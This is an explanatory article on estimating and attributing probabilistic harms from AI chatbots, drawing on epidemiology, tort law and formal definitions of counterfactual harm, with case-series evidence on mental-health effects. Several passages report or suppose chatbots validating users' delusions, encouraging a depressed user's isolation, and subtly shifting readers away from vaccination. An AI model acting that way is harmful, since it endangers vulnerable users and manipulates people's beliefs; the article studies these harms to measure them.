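# Attributing probabilistic harms to AI models

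## Harm that shows only as a change in rates

A probabilistic harm raises the chance or rate of injury in a group of people, but nobody can trace any particular injury to the cause. Radiation and industrial chemicals are familiar causes of such harm. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that answers questions for millions of people could also cause it, because a small flaw in the model's advice would not affect most users but would still increase the number of injuries. Attributing such harm means estimating how much of it the model added and deciding who is responsible, using methods from epidemiology (the study of disease in populations), statistics, law and moral philosophy.

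The problem is a practical one because so many people use chatbots. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a survey in which about one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least monthly. They also point out that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. We therefore lack the kind of population figures that exist for tobacco and have to use a hypothetical case instead.

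### An advice model with 10 million users

Suppose that 10 million people use a model for everyday advice over one year. Without the model, 30 in every 100,000 would suffer a certain injury that year, or 3,000 people. With it, 40 in every 100,000 do, or 4,000 people. The model has added 1,000 injuries, but nobody can tell which ones, because all 4,000 injured people used the model and have the same kind of injury.

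Epidemiologists call contact with a suspected cause an exposure. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, uses the word for anything from a workplace chemical to a genetic trait. For an AI model, exposure means using the model or being affected indirectly by its outputs. Parikh and colleagues call the first personal exposure and the second ambient exposure. A patient who has never used a chatbot still has ambient exposure if an algorithm sets her waiting time in the emergency department. The example counts only users, which keeps the arithmetic simple and probably understates the reach of a real system.

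The baseline risk is the chance of the injury in the comparator, the situation with which we compare the actual one. Here it is 30 in 100,000, but the choice of comparator changes how many injuries we attribute to the model. If the users would otherwise have searched the web, and web searches would have led to 35 injuries in 100,000, the model added 500 injuries rather than 1,000. Lawsuits over drugs raise the same difficulty. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) considers a woman who took the cholesterol drug Lipitor and developed diabetes. It finds an apparently "unresolvable ambiguity" in the comparison, since not taking the drug as she did could mean taking none or taking a different dose. A risk also needs a stated period, which is one year in the AI example. Benichou warns that risks may not carry over from one population to another, so a baseline from one country's users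 could be badly wrong for another's.

The risk difference is the risk with the exposure minus the baseline risk, here 10 in 100,000, or one extra injury for every 10,000 users. The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the baseline risk, here 40/30, or about 1.33. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter for American judges, gives an example in which 40 of 100 exposed people and 20 of 200 unexposed people are sick. The raw counts differ by a factor of two, but the rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so the relative risk is 4. Early studies found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers.

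A relative risk of 1.33 is small compared with that of smoking. Here it amounts to 1,000 added injuries only because so many people use the model and the injury is not extremely rare. If the risk were 3 in 100,000 without the model and 4 in 100,000 with it, the relative risk would still be 1.33, but there would be 100 added injuries. Measuring the total damage therefore requires the risk difference, although courts deciding one person's case mostly reason from the relative risk.

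### General and specific causation

General causation means that an exposure can cause a kind of injury, and specific causation means that it caused a particular person's injury. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) makes the same distinction between a product that could have caused the harm and one that did. In the example, the model raises the injury rate, so general causation is established, but we still don't know whether the model caused the injury of any particular user among the 4,000 injured.

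Epidemiologists establish only general causation and the size of the added risk. Green and colleagues place the cause of one individual's disease outside the science and treat it as a legal question, which judges have had to answer with figures borrowed from epidemiology. Statisticians similarly distinguish the effects of causes (what happens to injuries if 10 million people use this model?) from the causes of effects (was this user hurt because of the model?). Researchers can answer the first question with an experiment, but not the second, because they cannot rerun the injured user's year without the model.

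To decide specific causation, courts use the but-for test, asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) applies the test to Anders, who received a vaccine and then developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Anders without the vaccine, so a court has to rely on a probability. Under the more-likely-than-not standard of civil proof, the claimant must show a probability above one half that the conduct made the difference. If nothing distinguishes one injured user of the advice model from another, the chance that the model made the difference is roughly 1,000 in 4,000, or one in four, so all 4,000 users would lose on that evidence alone. The one-in-four figure depends on assumptions that matter a good deal when a single person's claim is at stake.

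The American Law Institute's guidance on disease cases, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, treats exposure, general causation and specific causation as ways to organise a court's analysis, not as separate requirements that every claimant must meet. For example, if an injury has only one possible cause, proof that the substance can cause it establishes both general and specific causation.

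### Four kinds of indeterminacy

The figures 3,000 and 4,000 are consistent with several situations that differ in what further evidence could establish. Saying only that "we cannot tell whom the model harmed" obscures this difference.

A model might tell people with a certain kind of chest pain that it will probably pass, and some who would otherwise have gone to hospital stay at home. For each person who then has a heart attack, we can suppose there is a fact about whether going to hospital would have saved them, though we don't know it. Transcripts and medical records might bring us closer to it.

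A change in rates shows only the net effect, not how many people were harmed and how many were helped. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two treatments for a disease from which half of all patients recover unaided. The first cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so 80 percent also survive. Even a perfect trial could not distinguish the treatments by their survival rates. But the first kills nobody, while the second kills some people who would have lived without treatment (one patient in ten, if the allergy is independent of natural resistance to the disease). The advice model's 1,000 added injuries are also a net figure. The model may have injured 1,000 people and protected none, or injured 1,500 and protected 500.

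Random sampling raises a deeper doubt about whether a safer design would have prevented a particular injury. A language model typically draws each piece of its answer at random from a list of weighted possibilities, so the same question can get a sound reply on one run and a dangerous one on the next. Suppose that a user of the advice model has a 40 in 100,000 chance of getting a reply that leads to injury, and that a safer design would have made it 30 in 100,000. If she gets such a reply, there may be no answer to whether the safer design would also have given her one, only a 30 in 100,000 chance that it would. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) describes causal models that allow for this by dropping the requirement that every question about what would have happened has a unique solution.

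Software takes its random numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knows that value can reproduce a reply by rerunning the same model under the same conditions. But a different model gives words different probabilities, so we could match one of its draws to the one that hurt the user only by convention. If this is right, better records will never identify the 1,000, and any responsibility has to attach to the raised chance of harm itself.

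When a chatbot acts alongside illness and isolation, attributing harm can be difficult even if the facts are clear. Suppose a man with depression lives alone, his chatbot encourages him to withdraw further, and he reaches a crisis that would not have happened if the illness, the isolation or the chatbot had been absent. The but-for test identifies each of the three as a cause. Epidemiologists picture such combinations as pies, following a 1976 model by Kenneth Rothman in which the slices are component causes and only a whole pie produces the disease. *The causal pie model* gives the example of electric light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. Each is fully a cause of the light, so the system contains "500% causality".

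Shares of causation therefore need not add up to 100 percent, and asking what percentage of the man's crisis the chatbot caused may have no good answer. The same injury can also come from different combinations of causes. *Educational note* gives the example of heart attacks, where oral contraceptives and smoking are part of a younger woman's combination but may be absent from an older man's. Many of the baseline 3,000 injuries would come from combinations that don't include the advice model. Some combinations can even require the exposure to be absent, as in one of the five that *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* sets out, and in those cases the exposure prevents the injury.

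A model can also do harm by slightly shifting many people's opinions. Parikh and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-written arguments changed people's attitudes as effectively as human ones. Suppose a model's phrasing makes each of 10 million readers very slightly less willing to accept a vaccine, without any of them noticing. Vaccination falls a little, infection spreads, and 1,000 more people become seriously ill, some of whom never used the model. In the chest-pain case, harmful advice made a large difference to a few people, whereas here the harm comes from the combined effect of tiny changes in nearly every reader. At least one reader must have decided differently because of the phrasing, and one could treat that reader's identity as one more unknown fact. But an infection passes through many people, so a given illness may not depend on any single reader's change of mind.

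### Why toxic substances came first

Accident cases seldom need scientific evidence of causation. When a passenger breaks a leg in a car crash, common experience rules out other explanations, as the Restatement passage in Open Casebook observes. Toxic substances typically cause disease rather than traumatic injury, and courts therefore need scientific evidence of the cause, according to the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025). Gold's *Causation in Toxic Torts* (1986) lists the difficulties: the illness appears years after the exposure, it has many other risk factors, and it occurs at some background rate even where no cause is apparent. A cancer carries no physical mark of its cause. Researchers also may not give people suspected poisons to test the effects, so the evidence usually consists of comparisons between groups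 that already had different exposures.

A few substances cause diseases that rarely occur otherwise, which makes it easier to trace individual cases to them. Certain cancers of the vagina and uterus were almost unknown among women whose mothers had not taken the drug DES, so a woman with such a cancer could identify its cause with some confidence. Most diseases cannot be traced this way, and neither could most injuries from bad advice.

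The best-known statement of the difficulty is Judge Weinstein's opinion in *In re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984), a suit by Vietnam veterans against the makers of a herbicide. He imagined 10 million people exposed to a product. Without the exposure, about 1,000 of them would be expected to develop a certain type of cancer, but 1,100 do. The product probably caused 100 of the cancers, but the chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is only about 9 percent, so under the traditional rule nobody recovers anything. If the product had more than doubled the rate, every patient could have recovered in full, including those who would have fallen ill anyway. Weinstein called this the problem of the indeterminate plaintiff.

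Whether an excess can be detected also depends on the size of the group. As a rough check against chance, he took the square root of the expected number of cases and asked whether the excess was more than twice that. For 1,000 expected cancers the threshold is about 63, so an excess of 100 passes. The advice model's excess of 1,000 over an expected 3,000 also passes, because the threshold is about 110. Among only 100,000 users, the same model would produce 40 injuries where one expected 30, and the excess of 10 would fall just short of the threshold of about 11. Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025) note in *Reference Guide on Toxicology* that the risks regulators accept, for example between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, are usually too small for epidemiologists to measure. The advice model's added risk of 1 in 10,000 is within that range, so detecting it would require a very large group and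 a trustworthy baseline.

In other suits, the uncertainty was about the defendant. A woman knew that DES had caused her illness but not which company had made the pills. Gold argued that this problem and that of the indeterminate plaintiff are fundamentally the same, because in both cases nobody can conclusively rule out alternative causes. A person who made a bad decision after consulting two chatbots and a search engine would face both kinds of uncertainty.

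AI use can be easier to document than chemical exposure because a transcript may record exactly what the user read, but it does not show what she would have done otherwise. Parikh and colleagues also complain that the companies hold the usage data. The companies update their models too, so the exposure can change during a study.

Weinstein saw that a court could be fairly sure a defendant had caused harm, and somewhat less sure how much, without being able to identify any particular victim. The advice model raises the questions of how much harm it added, compared with what, and who is responsible for that harm when any one of the 4,000 injured users might have suffered the same injury without it.

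## Counting the injuries a model adds

### Choosing the comparator

The advice model adds 1,000 injuries compared with a year in which its users had no AI help. That comparison suits someone estimating the total burden of the technology, but a company deciding whether to replace its old model needs a different one, and so does a court. The earlier figure for web searches was 35 injuries per 100,000 users. Suppose the rate would have been 45 with the model's predecessor and 36 with a safer design that the company could have built. The model's total is 4,000 in every row below.

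| Comparator | Injuries under the comparator | Difference the model makes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3,000 | 1,000 more |
| Web search | 3,500 | 500 more |
| Predecessor | 4,500 | 500 fewer |
| Feasible safer design | 3,600 | 400 more |

The company could truthfully advertise that its new model prevents 500 injuries a year and still lose a lawsuit over it. American courts commonly expect someone who alleges a defective design to show that a feasible alternative would have reduced the risk. The alleged wrong is then choosing this design over the better one, and that choice caused only the 400 injuries the better design would have avoided. The remaining 600 above the no-AI figure would result from offering any such model. To recover for those, claimants would need a different theory, such as that the company should not have released an advice model at all.

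People on opposite sides of a dispute tend to choose different comparators. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the comparison should include only what could have happened under that policy.

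In another of their cases, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures the driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. If the car could only hit the fence or the stationary vehicle ahead, hitting the fence was less harmful. Bob says the car could also have alerted him and he would have steered clear. The manufacturer had left that option out because its standard allowed drivers ten seconds to react and the crash was eight seconds away. A developer likewise benefits from listing only the designs it seriously considered, so a court should also look at designs the developer could have considered.

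### Excess and population attributable fractions

Let R₁ be the risk with the model and R₀ the baseline risk. Among N users we expect N × R₁ injuries, of which N × (R₁ − R₀) exceed the baseline. The excess as a share of all the users' injuries is (R₁ − R₀)/R₁. Dividing top and bottom by R₀ gives the excess fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, R₁/R₀. When the relative risk is 40/30, the excess fraction is 0.25. If we compare the model with the safer design instead, the relative risk is 40/36 and the excess fraction falls to 0.10.

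The comparator is easy to overlook in the short formula, but *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* makes it explicit. That paper takes the actual risk, subtracts the risk that would result if everyone's exposure were set to a chosen baseline value, and divides the difference by the actual risk. The baseline need not be zero exposure. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* uses a version that allows any alternative pattern of exposure, so one could also estimate what would happen if heavy chatbot users halved their use.

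The excess fraction covers users only. For a whole population we also need p, the share of people who use the model. The average risk is then pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, or R₀ × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the model it would be R₀. The difference as a share of the average risk is the population attributable fraction:

p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose the 10 million users live in a country of 40 million people, all with the same baseline risk. The 30 million non-users suffer 9,000 injuries and the users suffer 4,000, so the model accounts for 1,000 of the 13,000 injuries, or 7.7 percent. The formula gives the same result with p = 0.25. If only one person in 20 used the model, the fraction would be 1.6 percent, although the risk to each user would be unchanged.

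Benichou gives three conditions for reading this fraction as the share of injuries that removing the model would prevent: the estimate must be unbiased, the exposure must cause the injury, and removing it must leave other risk factors unchanged. Bias can be large. In one study of oral cancer, adjusting for other factors lowered the share attributed to smoking from 51.3 to 30.6 percent. The third condition is especially doubtful for AI, because people who lose a chatbot will probably turn to another source. If all 10 million users used web searches instead, withdrawing the model would prevent 500 injuries rather than 1,000.

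Fractions for several causes can add up to more than 1. Benichou describes a disease with two risk factors, each of which multiplies the risk by nine. A quarter of the population has neither factor and a 1 percent risk, half has one factor and a 9 percent risk, and a quarter has both and an 81 percent risk. Removing either factor would lower the average risk from 25 to 5 percent, so each factor accounts for 80 percent of cases, yet removing both would prevent only 96 percent. The fractions overlap because removing either factor lowers the risk for people with both from 81 to 9 percent, so many of the same prevented cases count towards both fractions.

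For the same reason, a company cannot assume that its share is at most what other causes leave unexplained. Benichou mentions an estimate that four known risk factors accounted for 41 percent of breast cancers, and points out that a newly discovered factor could still account for more than 59 percent. If depression accounts for 80 percent of some kind of crisis, a chatbot could still account for 50 percent of the same crises. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* obtains shares that sum to exactly 100 percent by assigning them to classes of causal pies instead of single exposures. How much each responsible party should pay is a separate, legal decision.

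Sums can also go wrong when nobody has both exposures. In *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20 percent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk and another 30 percent have one that triples it. Putting each exposure into the population formula separately gives 0.167 and 0.375, a total of 0.542, although together they account for only about 0.44 of cases. The total is too high because the formula for one exposure treats everybody else as being at baseline risk, when some of them have the other exposure. Dividing each exposure's excess risk by the true average risk gives 0.11 and 0.33, which add up correctly. An analyst comparing two chatbots with separate users could easily make this error.

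### Injuries brought forward

The excess fraction depends on whether an injury happens within the chosen period, not when. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) shows that it can therefore miss many cases that the exposure helped cause. The paper calls a case excess if it would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure, and etiologic if the exposure was a contributory cause. Every excess case is etiologic. But if, in a 20-year study, radiation gives leukaemia in year 10 to someone who would otherwise have developed it in year 15, the case is only etiologic.

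Their main example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, none in the first five years and six in the last five. Suppose the radiation brought every leukaemia forward by five years. Without it, the six late cases would have occurred after the study ended, and the other 18 would still have occurred within it. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25, but the radiation hastened all 24 cases, so the etiologic fraction is 1.0. If the radiation instead caused six of the leukaemias through mutations and had no effect on the other 18, both fractions are 0.25.

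A perfect comparison group of unexposed soldiers would show 18 cases under either biological model, so we could calculate the excess fraction from it but not the etiologic fraction. A larger study would not help, because the missing information is how radiation produces the disease.

A chatbot that makes crises happen sooner creates the same difficulty. Suppose that the advice model's 10 million users all start on the same day, and that 250 of them would have a mental-health crisis each month without the model. The model shortens the time to each crisis by a quarter, so a crisis due after eight months arrives after six, and one due after 16 months arrives after 12. In the first year we see all 4,000 crises due within 16 months, instead of the 3,000 due within 12. The excess fraction is 0.25, but the etiologic fraction is 1.0 because the model hastened every crisis, by two months on average.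 If the model had instead caused crises in 1,000 people who would never otherwise have had one, and had not affected the other 3,000, the yearly totals would be the same but both fractions would be 0.25.

This matters to a single claimant. Even if the model never prevents or delays a crisis, the chance that it affected the claimant at all could be anywhere from one in four to certainty. Company data on the number of crises could not settle the question. Transcripts might help if they showed that a crisis was already developing before the model gave any advice, though someone would still have to judge how fast it would have developed without that advice.

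The length of follow-up affects the excess fraction too. Greenland and Robins consider Americans born in 1860 who contracted rabies, and count deaths within 120 years of infection. Rabies killed all of them, so its etiologic fraction is 1. The excess fraction is zero, because they would all have died within 120 years anyway. If a chatbot only hastens crises that are bound to happen, a long enough study would also show no excess.

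But the etiologic fraction also doesn't reflect how much time a person loses. A soldier at the Somme whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell would have hit him counts the same as one who would otherwise have lived 70 more years. Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the lost time directly where timing matters, for example as the average reduction in life expectancy. This requires only a good comparison group. In the chatbot example, the users together lose 6,000 crisis-free months within the first year, whether the model hastened every crisis or created 1,000 new ones. This figure is more useful than either fraction to an evaluator who cannot tell the two mechanisms apart.

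Studies often report a ratio of the rates at which people fall ill over time. When the outcome is common, putting that ratio into (RR − 1)/RR may give neither the excess fraction nor the etiologic fraction. Greenland and Robins consider an exposure that halves everyone's remaining lifespan. It brings every death forward, so the etiologic fraction is 1. The death rate doubles in their example, so the formula gives 0.5, but the excess fraction is 0.27 if we count deaths up to the average lifespan of the unexposed. For an injury as rare as the one in the advice example, the ratio of rates almost equals the ratio of risks, but we still can't tell from either ratio how many injuries the model brought forward.

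### Injuries caused and injuries prevented

Even if timing doesn't matter, an excess of 1,000 is only the number of injuries the model caused minus the number it prevented. From here on, the model causes an injury if the user would have escaped it that year without the model, and prevents one if she escaped it only because of the model. The yearly totals would be the same whether the model caused 1,000 injuries and prevented none, or caused 3,000 and prevented 2,000 of the original 3,000.

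In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out how far data can narrow this range. He takes a website test in which half of users click on something under the old design and half do under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. He writes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" He proves that even unlimited data from a perfect experiment can only set limits on the number harmed, except in special cases such as when everyone of a given type has the same outcome under one of the options.

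The advice model caused at least 1,000 injuries, the net increase, and at most 4,000, the total that occurred. It prevented 1,000 fewer than it caused, so between zero and 3,000. Many analyses avoid this uncertainty by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the exposure never prevents the injury in anyone. Under that assumption, the model caused exactly 1,000 injuries. The assumption may be reasonable for a poison, but it is plainly false for an advice model that sends some people to hospital in time and keeps others at home.

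Information about the users can tighten the limits. Suppose half of them live near a clinic. Among those users, injuries fall from 2,500 to 1,000 with the model, and among the rest they rise from 500 to 3,000. These figures add up to the same totals, but we now know that the model caused at least 2,500 injuries and prevented at least 1,500. A developer that reports only an overall rate leaves out figures that could show this.

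### Two formal definitions of harm

On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson turned this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They choose a default action for comparison, such as giving no treatment, and subtract the value of the person's actual outcome from the value of the outcome she would have had under the default. The harm is the result, or zero if the result is negative. Benefit is the same calculation with the subtraction reversed. When they are unsure what would have happened, they average over the possibilities.

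Setting negative results to zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. The two treatments described earlier have the same survival rate, but the one that never kills has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of zero, while the one that sometimes kills has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the net difference in expected value, which is 0.3 for both treatments. Someone who cares only about the net result would therefore be indifferent between them.

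Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker avoid this by subtracting an extra penalty, λ times the expected harm, where λ is how averse she is to causing harm. They applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent. Such results depend on a causal model of how each patient would respond to different doses, which can't be determined from the trial's average outcomes alone.

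Beckers and colleagues begin with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if her outcome is below that level and choosing the action over some available alternative caused her to have that outcome instead of a better one. They also use a broader notion of cause than the but-for test. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. Beckers and colleagues ask what would have happened without the heart attack, holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. A crisis that a chatbot brings forward by two months can count as harm in the same way, even if another cause would have produced it within the year.

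The two groups get different numbers for the same treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the treatment that never kills harms 16 percent of patients, compared with zero under the other definition. One in five patients who receive it die, and if responses to the two treatments are independent, four-fifths of those patients would have survived on the other treatment. The treatment that sometimes kills harms 20 percent, because every death it causes counts as harm, even if the disease would have killed the patient anyway.

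Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A sufficiently harm-averse doctor would then let half her patients die rather than use a treatment that saves 80 percent. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison that can change with the question, and that doing nothing is harmful compared with a treatment the doctor had a duty to give. They also think their critics find harm too readily. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death and therefore as a harm, although no rescue could have succeeded.

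For AI, much of the dispute is about what users are entitled to expect. Suppose a user suffers an injury that would also have happened with no AI help, but not with a safer design. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the model merely failed to help her if the default action is no AI, but it harmed her if the default is the safer design. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the model harmed her if the default level is being uninjured and the safer design was an available alternative. Both definitions leave the crucial choice of default to whoever applies them. Beckers and colleagues give the example of tipping. Keeping the money harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in a country where he can't.

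Changing the default from one comparison to the next can produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one-sixth die and the rest keep the latent infection.
- A strong antibiotic cures half, with side effects, and leaves half with a highly drug-resistant infection.
- A weak antibiotic cures one-sixth without side effects and leaves the rest with a less resistant infection.

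At least half the patients do better on the strong drug than with no treatment, and at least half do better on the weak drug than on the strong one. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on the weak drug than with no treatment. Similarly, a company might approve each new model if at least as many users gain as lose compared with the previous model. Every release could pass this test, and the final model could still leave most users worse off than the original did.

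The circle arises because the rule counts people and ignores how much each gains or loses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on systems that learn to make decisions, defines a harm rate, the share of people who do worse, and a harm value, the size of their loss. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare the average value of outcomes, which always gives a consistent ranking. Keeping one comparator for all versions would also prevent the circle. The circle can't occur with a single yes-or-no injury, as in the advice example, because the share of people who gain minus the share who lose then equals the difference in injury rates.

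### Whether prevented injuries offset caused ones

Suppose a different model causes 1,000 injuries and prevents 1,500. Beckers and colleagues describe a debate among statisticians about such cases in medicine. Dawid and Senn would use a treatment whenever its average effect is positive, and that rule favours the model here. Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to harm. If an injury caused counts twice as much as one prevented, the model's harm outweighs its benefit, because the 1,000 injuries it causes count as 2,000 against the 1,500 it prevents.

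The case for offsetting is strongest when nobody can tell in advance who will gain and who will lose. Every user of this model then faces a lower overall risk than without it, and would have reason to choose it for her own sake. Refusing to release it would result in 500 more injuries. Kallus also showed that the data can't determine exactly how many injuries the model causes and how many it prevents, so a regulator who gives the two different weights is relying on uncertain figures.

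Beckers and colleagues object with the example of a hospital that kills Billy, a healthy passer-by, and uses his organs to save five patients. Most people think that saving five lives doesn't justify killing him. I don't think the example transfers directly to a chatbot, which doesn't single out a victim or use one person's injury as the means of helping another. It is more relevant when the people harmed are identifiable. In the clinic example, people without a clinic nearby suffer 2,500 more injuries while the others suffer 1,500 fewer, and no user far from a clinic has reason to accept that exchange. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when a policy places a disproportionate share of the harm on a group specified beforehand.

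The injuries a model prevents can also justify releasing it without cancelling the harm to the people it injures. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief still harms his victim if a sympathetic colleague replaces the money. Similarly, a user injured by bad advice gains nothing when the model prevents a stranger's injury.

The injuries a model prevents do much less to justify the ones it causes if the company could have prevented as many while causing fewer. In one version of the running example, the advice model causes 3,000 injuries and prevents 2,000. If a feasible design would have prevented the same 2,000 and caused only 1,000, total injuries would have been 2,000 instead of 4,000. The company could not then use the prevented injuries to excuse the 2,000 extra ones, since users could have had the same protection without the extra injuries.

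## Whether using AI raises the rate of an injury

In the running example, we assumed that 30 in 100,000 users would suffer the injury without the model. For a real chatbot, someone has to estimate that rate, which is the main difficulty in establishing general causation. Most of the research concerns mental health. Much of it consists of collected cases, which can suggest that a harm exists but provide no rate for comparison. Surveys compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, but these groups differ in other ways too. Randomised trials largely solve that problem, but the ones completed so far have measured loneliness and mood, not psychosis or suicide.

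### What counts as exposure

The distinction between personal and ambient exposure comes from research on air pollution. Researchers can study personal exposure by following people who use chatbots to different degrees. Ambient exposure is harder to study this way because, if an algorithm ranks everybody's search results, there is no unexposed group for comparison. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing whole populations or using policy changes, such as a new regulation that alters what everyone in a country sees.

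Whether someone uses AI is too crude a measure of personal exposure, so Parikh and colleagues would also record which tools people use, how intensively, for what purpose and how much they depend on them. In the US survey of 1,163 adults they analyse, about 20 percent of college-educated adults used generative AI daily, compared with 8 percent of those without a college education. Better-educated people also tend to be healthier, so a study that ignored education could miss harm caused by a chatbot.

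Standard methods assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's outcome, and that everyone exposed gets the same thing. According to Parikh and colleagues, AI violates both assumptions. When a user repeats a chatbot's bad advice to a friend, the friend is exposed too, which epidemiologists call interference. Suppose the advice model's users passed on enough bad advice to raise the injury rate among non-users from 30 to 33 in 100,000. A researcher comparing the two groups would find 7 extra injuries per 100,000 users instead of 10, and would miss the extra injuries among non-users.

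Chatbots also adapt to each user. Two people may each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot, one using it as a tutor and the other confiding in it about a divorce. Even an accurate estimate of the average effect on the two could be a poor guide to what would happen if more people began to confide in it.

Third, companies update their models, which makes the added risk difficult to measure. Suppose the advice model adds injuries at a yearly rate of 10 in 100,000 until an update halfway through the year cuts this to 2. A one-year study would find an added risk of 6 in 100,000, which is wrong for both versions. But updates can help researchers too. Parikh and colleagues point out that a change to a platform's safety filters creates a natural experiment, because it alters many people's exposure at a time they didn't choose.

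They illustrate their approach with a proposed study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17. Participants would have no previous diagnosis of depression. For 12 months, researchers would measure chatbot use through self-reports and app logs. They would count a depressive episode if a participant scored at least 11 on a standard questionnaire or received a clinical diagnosis. They would also record each participant's initial mental health, socioeconomic status, social media use and relationships with peers, since these could affect both chatbot use and depression.

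The analysis would be difficult because mood and chatbot use can affect each other. Suppose a girl feels low in March and therefore uses a chatbot more in April. To estimate the effect of her April use, researchers need to adjust for her mood in March. But her chatbot use in February may have contributed to that low mood, and ordinary adjustment would remove this part of the chatbot's effect.

The marginal structural model, one method that Parikh and colleagues recommend, handles this by weighting each participant by one divided by the probability that someone with her history would use the chatbot as much as she did. If only one in five girls with low mood uses it rarely, each girl who does so counts five times. In the weighted group, earlier mood no longer predicts chatbot use. But the method can correct only for what researchers have measured. If some participants turned to the chatbot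 after a bereavement that nobody recorded, the estimate would still be biased.

Parikh and colleagues also want to separate the effects of the chatbot from the effects of giving up other activities to use it. Whether to do so depends on what we compare the chatbot with. The time adolescents lose with friends is part of the effect if the alternative is having no chatbots, but not if the alternative is a safer design that takes up just as much time.

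### Cases without a comparison group

To calculate a relative risk, we need to know how many people were exposed, how many were not, and how many in each group were injured. Collections of cases usually include only the number of people who were both exposed and injured. That can be enough when the injury is very rare without the exposure, as with the cancers caused by the drug DES. But delusions, depression and suicide were all common before chatbots existed.

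The largest early search for cases covered the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Among more than 10 million clinical notes, psychiatrists at Aarhus University found 181 that mentioned chatbots or ChatGPT, concerning 126 patients. They judged the notes on 38 of these patients to be compatible with harm. The most frequent categories were delusions (11 patients), suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Notes on 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as companionship or learning about an illness.

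The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of all those in the search, but that percentage doesn't measure the risk of harm from chatbots. Staff didn't systematically ask patients about chatbot use, so they probably missed many cases. The psychiatrists acknowledged that the notes also don't show how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot. The number of entries describing possible harm rose over time, but NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* quotes one of the psychiatrists, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, as saying that greater awareness among staff probably caused part of the rise.

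Østergaard nevertheless concluded, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. This may be sensible advice, since a psychiatrist can recommend caution before anyone has proved a danger. In the press, Gioino (2026) went further, writing in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* that the study had found "an increase in suicidal ideation and self-harm". The psychiatrists had counted six patients, with no earlier rate or unexposed group for comparison. Gioino also stressed that "only 32" of nearly 54,000 records described relief from loneliness, but the same records contained only 38 cases of possible harm.

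*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project. Of these, 95 were about the person reporting and 90 about someone else, usually a relative or partner. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Everyone who submitted a report already believed that a chatbot had caused harm, and people who had used chatbots without harm had no reason to take part. Morrin and colleagues therefore present the reports as an early warning, not as evidence of prevalence or causation.

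In 47 of the 102 reported cases with delusions, the person believed that the AI was conscious, which seems to implicate chatbots more directly. But people with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time, including radio and television, so a person with a delusion about AI could have had one about something else if chatbots didn't exist.

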